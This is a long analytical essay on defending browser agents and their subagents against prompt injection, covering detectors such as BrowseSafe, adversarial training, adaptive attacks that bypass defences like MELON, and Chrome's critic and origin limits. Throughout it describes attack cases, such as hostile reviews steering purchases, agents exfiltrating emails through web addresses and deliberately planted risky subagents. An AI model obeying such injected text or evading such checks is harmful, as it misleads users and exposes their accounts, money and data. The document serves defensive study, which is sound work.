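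*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the acting model read more of each page. The system replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders labelled "user comment", "advertisement" and so on. The acting model can read the rest and choose its steps as it goes. To learn something from a hidden comment, it gives the quarantined model the comment's number, a question and the type of answer required. The answer can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date or an item from a fixed list. The system rejects anything else, although in one version the quarantined model can return free text if the user approves it.

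For a subagent, this would mean filling in a form instead of writing a report. A field that accepts only a number can't hold an instruction such as "ignore the user and open this site", though the number can still be wrong.

### What a score can still do

Suppose that a subagent reads the reviews of a laptop and returns either a 1,000-character report or a whole-number score from 1 to 5. One way to compare the two is by how much information an attacker could put in them. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the report uses only the 26 letters and spaces, the upper limits are:

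```
report:   1,000 × log2(27) ≈ 4,755 bits
score:    log2(5)          ≈ 2.3 bits
```

The report can contain new instructions for the parent. A hostile review might get the subagent to write that the shop now takes orders on another site, and to include the address. The parent might then go there and enter the user's card details. The score can't contain a site's address or a step the parent wasn't already considering.

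But one bit is enough to decide between two laptops. Suppose that, based on the genuine reviews, the subagent would give the Aster 14 a 3 and its rival a 4. If a hostile review gets the subagent to return a 5 for the Aster, the parent orders the Aster. The user asked for every one of these steps. If the attacker sells the Aster, that order is probably all they wanted.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* against systems that rely on short answers, because a single bit can be enough to make the acting model take a path the attacker prefers. Zverev and colleagues likewise object that content masking leaves agents open to data injection.

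Nikolić and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that a system can limit it by asking about each review separately, in a fresh context. Suppose the Aster has nine genuine reviews that average 3, while its rival averages 3.6. If one model reads all the reviews together, a single hostile review could change the overall score to 5. If separate calls score each review and ordinary code calculates the average, each hostile review counts only once:

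| Hostile reviews scored 5 | Aster's average | Laptop the agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | Rival |
| 1 | 3.20 | Rival |
| 2 | 3.36 | Rival |
| 3 | 3.50 | Rival |
| 4 | 3.62 | Aster |

The attacker now needs four reviews. They might as well post ordinary fake praise, which would mislead a human shopper too.

Averaging doesn't help when the answer depends on one piece of text. Nikolić and colleagues describe an agent that picks one item from a list, such as the right software repository, by asking the quarantined model about each candidate. An attacker who controls one candidate can make it appear to match. They suggest asking about every candidate and treating multiple matches as a sign of tampering.

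The effect of a false score also depends on what the parent agent does with it. In the original errand, the parent only writes a comparison, so the user would find a misleading number in a document, but in the extended errand the parent spends the user's money.

### Reports that hide where a claim came from

Some evidence suggests that delegation can make an attack harder to notice. A model that reads a hostile review directly sees its odd wording, its position on the page and perhaps the reviewer's name. A subagent may omit these details and state the review's claim in the same tone as the rest of its report. The parent agent can't check the report against the page without reading the page itself, which delegating was meant to avoid.

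*Mind the Web* (2025) describes a test in which text on a travel page told OpenAI's Operator that the visible content was a temporary template and to summarise something else. Operator gave the user an unrelated summary about New York City. The user was working with Operator directly and could look at the page. If Operator had been a subagent, its parent would have received a fluent summary of the wrong subject. A parent might notice an error that large, but probably not a changed price or phone number.

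Seip and colleagues measured how often agents accept false values when they read the source themselves. They wrote 78 tasks in which an attacker replaces something the task needs, such as a colleague's email address or a link to software. An unprotected agent running on Qwen3.8-27B fell for 43.6% of these attacks at least once in three attempts, and one running on GPT-5.6-Luna fell for 38.5% in a single attempt.

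Stronger models resist attacks better. In a separate set of ten hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. The agent had access to the false address in those tests. If a subagent had reported only that a colleague wanted the sales figures, even a careful parent agent would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

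A subagent's report could keep some of these clues by including the kind of source record that Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend for an agent's memory. Ordinary code would have to add the record, since a misled subagent might get it wrong.

### How much parents trust their subagents

A parent could also ask several subagents and compare their answers. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether parents make good use of disagreement among subagents. In each of the 1,890 tasks, a parent could consult four subagents about work on a set of files. The researchers secretly gave one subagent a risky goal, such as ignoring a danger or following an attacker's instructions. The parent couldn't change the files itself, so it had to authorise a subagent to do it.

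When one subagent gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the parent still followed the advice or let the risky subagent do the work in 72.0% of runs, averaged over 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0%. Most tasks produced no contradicting evidence, including 73.2% of tasks when parents could choose how many subagents to consult.

Consulting all four subagents reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% in tasks where at least one subagent gave such advice. However, the percentage of tasks in which the risk spread was only about five points lower. The timing of the parent's correction mattered more. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the parent corrected its decision before any agent acted, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

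The parents also relied on labels describing each subagent's model, which Mao and colleagues sometimes falsified. Swapping the labels "same model family as the parent" and "different family" raised the share of tasks in which the parent obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. In trials with one parent model, hiding the labels improved most of the safety measures, while certifying them as genuine increased the harm at the end of the task. A certificate shows which model wrote a report, but that model may have read a hostile page.

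The 72.0% figure needs some caution because the researchers put the risky goal in the subagent's own instructions, a stronger attack than is possible from most web pages. The figure also doesn't measure actual damage. Two Kimi models followed contradicted advice more often than any others, yet had the lowest harm scores among the eight models tested with the same software. The results still show that a parent agent may continue despite a warning from one subagent.

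### Do injections spread between agents?

Researchers worried about injected text spreading between agents before they had many measurements of it. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) cites work by Lee and Tiwari in which injected text spread through a network of agents, with each affected agent passing it on in ordinary messages. The text can spread this way because agents often treat each other's messages as trusted.

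More recent results are mixed. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents in which the attacker controlled some of the content but none of the agents. Injections passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks on the agent that coordinated the others succeeded 28% of the time but did more damage. In one type of coordinator attack, the coordinator sent sensitive work to an agent that lacked the necessary safeguards.

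*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found much less spread in attempts to extract a secret. In a group chat, one agent revealed the secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. In a system where a main agent coordinated subagents, sending a prompt once failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three out of five. These samples are too small to establish a general success rate, though they suggest that repetition helps the attacker.

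Dividing a task among agents can make harmful requests more likely to succeed, even without prompt injection. Hagag and colleagues gave browser agents 100 harmful requests, such as stealing login details. Qwen3-235B completed 17% of them working alone and 36% working as a coordinator with several specialists, a difference of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). One likely reason is that each specialist receives only a small part of the task, which can look harmless by itself. Adding a safety instruction to the agents' prompts lowered the rate to 7%, so the extra risk was avoidable.

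Hagag and colleagues used browser agents without injections in that test, while Mao and colleagues planted the hostile goal themselves. Neither study measured how often text from a web page passes through an honest subagent's report and changes what the parent agent does.

### Logins, tools, reports and trust

The same hostile review can have very different consequences depending on how the developer sets up the subagent. The most important choices are whether the subagent inherits the user's logins, which tools it has, what form its report takes and how much the parent agent trusts that report. The table shows the worst result the developer should plan for in the extended laptop errand.

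| Subagent's access | Form of report | Worst result of a hostile review |
|---|---|---|
| User's logins and full browsing tools | Free text | The subagent misuses the user's accounts before it reports anything |
| Full browsing tools, no logins | Free text | The subagent leaks details from its request, or passes harmful advice to the parent |
| No tools; the service supplies the reviews | Free text | The subagent passes harmful advice to the parent |
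| No tools; the service supplies the reviews | Score from 1 to 5 | The parent orders the wrong laptop |

A subagent can have its own context and still share the user's logins. Comet starts its subagents through an extension in the user's own browser, so they probably share the user's login sessions. A subagent that only reads public reviews doesn't need them. The parent should also leave private details out of its request, because a subagent that can open web addresses can send those details to an attacker, as Antigravity's did.

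The parent's access matters in the last three rows. To order a laptop, the parent has to be logged in to the shop and able to pay, so harmful advice in a free-text report reaches a model that can act on it. If the parent receives only a score, it can still make a bad purchase, but it gets no new address to visit or instruction to follow.

A confirmation step before the purchase would help only if the user could tell something was wrong. "Order the Aster 14, rated 5 out of 5?" gives them little information to judge by. Ordinary code could add that the rating is based on ten reviews and that nine of them average 3. The user could then catch the error without reading the reviews.

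## Can injected instructions be caught in what a tool returns?

One piece of code that checks tool results can cover every website and task, and Zhang and colleagues built their defence, BrowseSafe, on this idea. OpenAI and Anthropic also train the model itself to ignore instructions in web content. With either method, the acting model still reads ordinary pages, and the user's safety depends on a model recognising an attacker's instruction among harmless text.

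### How BrowseSafe checks a page

The check comes between the browser's result and the agent's history:

```
result = run_in_browser(call)
if the tool can return outside content:
    raw = result without its AI-written parts
    chunks = split(raw)
    if the detector flags any chunk:
        result = notice that the content was withheld
add call and result to history
```

The detector is itself a language model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that takes fairly little compute to run, on examples of hostile and harmless pages. If a page is too long for the detector, the system splits it into chunks that don't overlap, checks them in parallel, and blocks the whole page if any chunk is judged hostile. An attacker might get around this by spreading an attack over several chunks, each harmless by itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a footer that works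 together with code at the top of the page, and leave the problem to future research.

The detector gives each page a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a page counts as malicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model, which can also help a security team find new kinds of attack.

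To save time, the detector runs while the main model plans its next step. The service has to hold that step until the detector finishes, or the agent could act on a page that the detector was about to reject.

When the system blocks a page, it replaces the page with a notice. Without an explanation, the agent might assume the page failed to load and try again. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, because the model could still be manipulated by them while describing the danger to the user. An attacker could also use such a description to improve the next attempt.

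If one review on the second shop's page contains an injection, blocking the whole page also keeps the agent on the laptop errand from seeing the price and specifications. A dishonest competitor could post a crude injection in a shop's reviews to make agents skip the shop.

### What the benchmark measured

Zhang and colleagues built realistic pages using 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users. They then added attacks to some of the pages, often by having a language model rewrite part of the page. The benchmark has 14,719 pages, 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing. About half of the test pages contain an attack.

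Nearly all the pages also contain distractors, harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields holding security tokens. The detectors in the study averaged about 90% balanced accuracy on pages without distractors and about 81% on pages with three. Many detectors had apparently learned to treat complicated markup as a sign of an attack.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are real attacks). For BrowseSafe:

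```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 0.978 × 0.841 / (0.978 + 0.841)
   ≈ 0.904
```

The table compares BrowseSafe with some of the 2025 models in the same test. The last column is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 0.360 | 0.221 | Under 1% |
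| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 0.796 | 0.664 | Under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 0.810 | 0.866 | 27% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.855 | 0.792 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest thinking | 0.863 | 0.801 | 5.5% |
| BrowseSafe | 0.904 | 0.841 | 1.7% |

Haiku 4.5 caught more attacks than BrowseSafe did, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless pages. Sonnet 4.5 came closest to BrowseSafe on F1, but it took 23 to 36 seconds per page, depending on its settings, compared with less than a second for BrowseSafe. Sonnet 4.5 would therefore add at least 19 minutes to a task with 50 pages. It also refused to classify hundreds of pages, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm.

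The comparison somewhat favors BrowseSafe, because it was trained on pages from the same generator as the test pages and the other models weren't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training. Those models are also a year old, and current general-purpose models would probably do better.

### Which attacks get through

BrowseSafe's recall was 0.841, so it missed about one attack in six. The misses were mostly in visible text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.99 for attacks in an HTML comment or a hidden form field, but 0.86 for attacks that a model had worked into an ordinary paragraph. If the false-alarm rate was the same as in the whole test, BrowseSafe caught only about 74% of these paragraph attacks.

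In the laptop errand, a customer who posts a review can usually write only visible text, where the detector is weakest.

Detection also depends on how an attack is worded. Averaged over all the detectors, balanced accuracy was about 85% for attacks phrased as blunt commands and about 75% for those disguised as routine business text. Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest of the 11 types to detect, at 76.0%.

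Zhang and colleagues also retrained the detector several times, each time leaving one kind of example out of the training data and then testing on it. F1 was 0.935 on unseen websites, slightly better than the baseline of 0.905. It fell to 0.863 on unseen attack types and 0.788 on unseen placements, which are positions in the page where no attack appeared in the training data. The last result is the most worrying, because attackers choose where to put their text and have good reason to pick somewhere new.

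BrowseSafe also examines only text, and Zhang and colleagues excluded malicious images from the benchmark. But many agents work partly from screenshots, and an advertiser can put instructions in an image, where a scan of the HTML won't find them. These agents would need a second detector for screenshots.

### False alarms over a long task

Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated BrowseSafe at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless pages. That seems low, but an agent may read dozens of pages in a single task. If a detector flags a share f of harmless pages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless pages is:

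```
1 − (1 − f)^n

for f = 0.01 and n = 50:   1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39
```

The published results imply a false positive rate nearer 1.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that pass. With balanced accuracy at 0.912 and recall at 0.841, the share that passed was 2 × 0.912 − 0.841, or 98.3%.

| Harmless pages read | At least one false alarm, at 1% | At 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
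| 10 | 10% | 16% |
| 50 | 39% | 58% |
| 200 | 87% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system that recovers well from interruptions could accept a 5% false-alarm rate to catch more attacks. At that rate, 92% of tasks with 50 harmless pages would have at least one false alarm.

Real agents may do better than this. The test pages are full of distractors, so ordinary pages might cause fewer false alarms. The errors probably aren't independent either. A detector that flags one page of a shop will tend to flag the others, so false alarms would cluster on a few sites. Agents couldn't use those sites at all, but most tasks would be unaffected. And each false alarm blocks one page, which the agent can often replace with another source.

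Chunking raises the share of harmless pages that are blocked. The models in the test received whole pages, so the 1.7% is presumably a per-page rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks and each page had five chunks, it would flag about 4.9% of harmless pages, because one alarm blocks the page.

The precision of 0.978 would also fall sharply in everyday use, where far fewer than half of all pages are hostile. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an attack. BrowseSafe would catch that attack 84% of the time and raise about 17 false alarms per 1,000 pages, so only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Developers who receive complaints about blocked pages will want to raise the threshold, which would let more attacks through.

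### Training the model to ignore instructions

A separate detector may examine the page without access to the user's request. The acting model has the request in its context, so it can in principle recognise that a review asking for the user's email address is unrelated to the task. It can also ignore the review and still use the price. This kind of training applies to text from any source, including the tool descriptions and web addresses that a check on tool results would miss.

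OpenAI uses adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red produces injections and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests published in September. Successful attacks therefore fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

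Other models in the same family may protect users less. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol. If that figure comes from the same test as Astra's, attacks on Sol succeed nearly 14 times as often as attacks on Astra.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Anthropic lists browser use among the areas where prompt injection resistance improved most over Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

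Both companies also use tests from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. These figures give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts | Figure published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
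| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The comparison between the two companies is rough because they may have used different sets of attacks. The progress within each company is clearer.

OpenAI's version of the test also mixes coding, computer use and tool use, and an average across them can hide a weakness in one. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. That model dates from February 2026 and its successors are much stronger, but a browser agent is more like the computer-use setting than the coding one.

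Another OpenAI test, designed to study communication between agents, is closer to browsing. An agent on a browsing task finds a message board with posts that encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra sometimes used the board but never followed them.

Resistance can also weaken from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found regressions in its November models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get around a model's rules, and adjusted the models in response. Jailbreaks differ from injected web content, but OpenAI uses similar training against both.

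### Attackers who adapt

All these results depend on which attacks the testers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most published defences look strong only because their developers tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. Its attack success rate was above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

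Their search method works in a cycle. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, keeps the best and has a language model write variations on them. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. These are some of the results for defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
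|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a neutral request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

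MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of the attacks in the standard test. MELON, another defence, runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool calls, the calls probably came from the page, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Nasr and colleagues bypassed MELON with text that told the model to behave normally whenever its task was a summary, so the malicious call appeared only in the first run.

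Many of the texts that got past the detectors didn't look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a routine record-keeping rule. A detector strict enough to stop that sentence would cause more false alarms, because it would also stop a lot of genuine workplace text. On a selected set of cases, the search for such texts succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

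BrowseSafe wasn't among the 12 because Zhang and colleagues published it a month later. But they tested it on a fixed set of pages, the practice Nasr and colleagues criticise, so no attacker could see the detector's verdict and try again. Real attackers may be able to, because Perplexity has published the detector for anyone to download. They could run the search on their own computers until a text passes, although the version that protects Comet may differ.

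The MetaSecAlign result doesn't carry over as directly to current models, because MetaSecAlign was trained on attacks generated in advance. Nasr and colleagues write that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful resistance only when it included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack covered by that search. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red seems to follow this approach, so it may well hold up better than the 2025 defences did.

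The latest scores aren't good evidence of that, though. Gray Swan collected the attacks in OpenAI's test by April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. GPT-Red can adapt its attacks, but Astra trained against it. OpenAI describes using a second attacker that it had kept out of training for its jailbreak tests, but it doesn't describe one for prompt injection.

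Anthropic has tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an earlier version and describes this as still a meaningful risk. Unlike this attacker, the people in the competition could also invent new techniques.

### What several layers can achieve

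Few developers claim that a detector or a trained model will stop every attack. They argue that several imperfect layers make attacks expensive. Suppose a detector misses 16% of attacks and the acting model obeys 2% of those it reads. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, only about 0.3% of attacks would succeed:

```
0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032
```

Against a determined attacker, the detector's failures and the model's are related, because the attacker can search for a text that both passes the detector and persuades the model. Nasr and colleagues found such texts even when they combined several detectors. In the February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker with that many attempts would still have succeeded more often than not.

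The best argument for detectors is that most attackers lack the advantages Nasr and colleagues assumed. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. In the detector tests, their search also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who posts a review in the hope that a stranger's agent will read it gets few attempts and little feedback. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited component, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to deploy.

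How much a low attack success rate helps depends on the attacker. Someone trying to rob a particular person may have to succeed within a few tries, so a success rate of 1% or 2% is a serious obstacle. But an attacker willing to rob anybody can test the text on their own subscription, then place it where many agents will read it. At a success rate of 0.1%, an advertisement that reaches 100,000 agents would still hijack about 100 of them.

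Zhang and colleagues designed BrowseSafe as one component of a larger system. Another component could examine each tool call for signs that the model is already following injected instructions, such as private text in a web address. They propose linking the two, so that when BrowseSafe lets a borderline page through, the check on the agent's next actions becomes stricter. They expect this to help but haven't yet measured whether it does.

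## Is it enough to limit which sites the agent can use and to check its actions?

Chrome's security team expects that a web page will sometimes fool the model, so its design limits what the agent can do next. These limits don't depend on detecting hostile text. If the agent on the laptop errand has no way to open the user's email, a review can't make it do so, however persuasive the text is.

### The checks in Chrome

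Parker described the design in December 2025. It starts with the planner, a Gemini model that reads web pages and proposes the agent's next action. Google trains the planner on known attacks, and the later checks are there in case that training fails.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then judges whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives data about the action but not the page, so an attacker's text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try something else or, after repeated failures, hand the task back to the user. Google drew partly on Willison's two-model pattern and on CaMeL. In Chrome, however, the planner reads untrusted text, and only the critic works without it.

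Chrome also limits the agent to certain origins. For each task, the planner proposes origins and a gating function decides which are relevant. Like the critic, the gating function doesn't receive web content. The model may receive content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins the agent may also click and type. The browser can withhold content from all other origins, including an advertiser's frame inside a permitted page. The planner can use pages the user has shared with it, but it can't add an origin without the gating function's approval.

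For the laptop errand, the two shops would naturally be read-only and the document read-writable. A hostile review could still lead the agent to write false text into the document, but not to post the document's contents on a shop's site. But many shops show specifications only after a click, or require the visitor to type into a search box. The agent would need write access to those shops, so most sites in a typical task would probably be read-writable.

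When the planner wants to open a site outside the readable set, a version of the critic decides whether the site is relevant before Chrome loads it. Chrome makes the same check when a page moves to a new origin by itself, as happened when Trail of Bits' attack on Comet went from the attacker's site to Gmail. A fixed rule also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones. In the Comet attack, the agent sent the stolen emails out inside a web address, and no public address would contain them. Trail of Bits has also extracted data through web searches, and Parker doesn't explain how Chrome's rule treats those.

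While the planner is working, a classifier checks every page for prompt injection, and Chrome blocks actions based on any page the classifier flags. BrowseSafe uses much the same method, and Parker acknowledges that Chrome's classifier can't catch everything.

The last check is the user. The agent asks for confirmation before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical sites, and before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential steps, but software has to recognise which steps are consequential and can miss one. The user can also follow a log of the agent's steps and stop the task at any time.

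### What Google shipped and what changed in 2026

According to Parker, Chrome's first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to learn how the limits affected real tasks. A hijacked agent therefore couldn't click or type on an unrelated site, but an unrelated advertiser's frame could still put text into the planner's context.

Google had not yet released the agent to preview users in mid-January 2026, according to *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026). Auto browse launched on January 28. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of comparing prices across airline and hotel websites, a task that makes it hard to keep the set of permitted origins small. By April, the security team was adjusting the checks in response to real use and had built more sets of test attacks, according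 to *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026).

The agent's access then grew. In July, Google connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, another of its agents. With the user's permission, Spark can use signed-in accounts and saved credentials in Chrome, though sensitive actions still need approval (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). In October, Google extended auto browse to some subscribers in India, on Android and desktop computers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*).

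Google's published account of the limits changed less. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described the critic, the restriction to relevant origins and the pauses for approval. Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background, and companies can apply their rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees. But Berschadski doesn't distinguish between readable and writable origins, so it is unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the model.

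Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries. Outsiders can test a boundary with little ambiguity, since an agent that clicks on a forbidden site has broken the rule. It is much harder to agree on whether a model resists persuasion well enough.

### A rule based on what the agent has read

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter extension of the same-origin policy. The agent's software would keep a list of the origins of every page and attachment in the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. The list would then determine which requests the agent can make:

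```
no origin in the context        →  requests to any site
one origin in the context       →  requests to that origin only
several origins in the context  →  no requests
```

The last line is so strict because once the context contains text from several origins, nobody can tell which one influenced the model's output. Ordinary code could enforce the whole rule without a model having to judge whether a site is relevant.

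The rule would have stopped the Comet theft. After the redirect, the context would have contained text from both the attacker's site and Gmail, so the agent couldn't have made the later request that carried the emails away. Unfortunately, the rule also stops the laptop errand:

| Next request | Origins already in the context | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first shop | None | Yes |
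| Open the first shop's specifications | First shop | Yes |
| Open the second shop | First shop | No |
| Write to the document, if the user attached both shops' pages | Both shops | No |

The agent can't even read the second shop's price. Starting with a web search is worse, because Trail of Bits recommends treating search results as content from several origins. The agent could search for the laptop but couldn't open any of the results. The user would have to start a new chat for each shop and copy the answers into the document by hand.

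Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, so it may not intend developers to apply it this literally. The rule suits tasks that stay on one site, such as summarising a thread or filling in a form from the user's instructions. Other tasks need exceptions, and somebody has to decide when to grant them.

### Asking before data crosses sites

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, gives that decision to the user. The agent can read as many sites as it likes. SOPGuard checks the origin of its text when it tries to write to a page:

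```
labels = origins of the text to be written
if any label differs from the open page's origin:
    ask the user to approve or deny
```

The difficult part is working out which labels each piece of data should have. When the agent reads a price of £849 on the first shop's page, SOPGuard stores the page's content with the shop's origin as its label. Suppose the agent then calculates that the Aster 14 costs £60 less than its rival. That figure appears on neither page but is derived from both, so it should have both shops' labels. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which stored items contributed to each new result, then combines their labels.

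A simpler system could give every new piece of text the labels of everything the agent had read. An attacker couldn't interfere with that, but it would cause constant false alarms. Once the agent had visited the shops, even copying a heading from one part of the user's document to another would trigger a warning.

Relying on the model makes SOPGuard more usable but also gives attackers a new target. A hostile page can try to trick the model into labelling the text it is about to write as coming only from that page. If this works, no warning appears. Wang and colleagues tried this with little success, but they accept that stronger attacks may be possible. Some labelling errors do no harm. If the model fails to record that the £60 figure came partly from the second shop, the warning still appears because the first shop's label differs from the document's.

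SOPGuard, as Wang and colleagues describe it, makes this check when the agent uses tools that fill in or type text. It would also need to check requests for web addresses, since those can carry data out too. Even then, an agent can reveal private information without writing any text, through its choice of links, as the *AgentTell* experiments found.

On the laptop errand, SOPGuard would warn the user when the agent wrote the comparison. If the agent filled in a table of ten cells one at a time, the user might get ten warnings about a transfer they had requested. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy isn't necessary for safety, partly because many legitimate tasks need data to cross origins. Wang and colleagues anticipated this need, so SOPGuard asks for approval instead of blocking the transfer. In their example, a user wants order details from a shop sent to a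 trusted contact on Discord. Once the user approves the transfer, Wang and colleagues regard it as equivalent to the user copying and pasting by hand.

This equivalence is only partial, because the SOPGuard user approves text that the agent selected, while someone who copies text by hand selects it themselves. Suppose a hostile message on Discord makes the agent add the user's saved payment details to the order details. The pop-up would still show the same two origins, the shop and Discord, so the user would notice the addition only by inspecting the text.

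### Harm on a single site

Zverev and colleagues also argue that the same-origin policy isn't enough, because an attacker can do a lot of damage within one site. In Trail of Bits' own Instagram attack, for example, the hostile message and the data it targeted were in the same account. If the agent had had a tool for operating the page, it could also have sent that data to the attacker through Instagram's chat. Trail of Bits' proposed rule would allow this, since Instagram would be the only origin in the context. SOPGuard wouldn't warn the user either. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, more than half of the attacks got past it, although those tests let the attacker dictate the output of any model that had read hostile text.

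Chrome would depend on the critic here. The critic should reject an attempt to send a message if the user had only asked for a summary of their messages, but it would have much more trouble catching an unwanted message if the user had asked the agent to reply to one, because sending a message is then part of the task.

W3C, the web's main standards body, discussed the same problem in a session recorded in *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). One participant asked what would stop a shop from using prompt injection to sell the user a product at a modestly inflated price. A spending limit wouldn't help if the price stayed below it.

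Another participant replied that fixed limits should form an "outer envelope" around the agent. They would restrict the sites where it can act, paste data, or fill in saved passwords and card numbers. The participant expected this to eliminate a major part of the threat, and thought defences in the model might then be good enough for many of the remaining actions. Buying an overpriced sweater is also less alarming than letting a shop, or a stranger commenting on its site, read the user's email.

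That seems right for any one user, but the first participant also argued that people respond to marketing in different ways, whereas a great many users may share the same agent. A trick that works on the agent would affect nearly all of them, and a shop could make a business out of it while staying within the limits on the agent's sites and actions.

The envelope can also exclude useful content. A third participant pointed out that someone planning a trip might want the agent to notice an advertisement for a discounted flight, but not one claiming that their computer has a virus. Both ads could be in frames from unrelated origins, which Chrome's full design would hide from the agent. Users may also find it frustrating when the agent can't help with something they can see on the page.

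### What a check can learn about a click

Parker writes that the critic has "less context" than the planner but a simpler job, since it only approves or rejects actions. That limited context is enough to stop some attacks. Comparing laptops doesn't require opening the user's bank site, so the critic can reject that action using only the request and the address.

A critic that sees only the user's request and the proposed action can't catch every mistake. Suppose the user asks for the better-reviewed of two laptops, and a hostile review misleads the planner into choosing the wrong one. The proposed purchase still appears to match the request. The critic could detect the mistake only by reading the reviews, but then the hostile review could mislead it too.

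Text that the agent is about to type poses a similar problem. If the critic sees the text, a hostile page may be able to influence the critic through the planner's wording. If the critic doesn't see it, it can't tell whether the agent is typing a laptop's price or the user's home address. Parker says that the critic receives no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content", so it may receive filtered content, but he doesn't say what the filter would let through.

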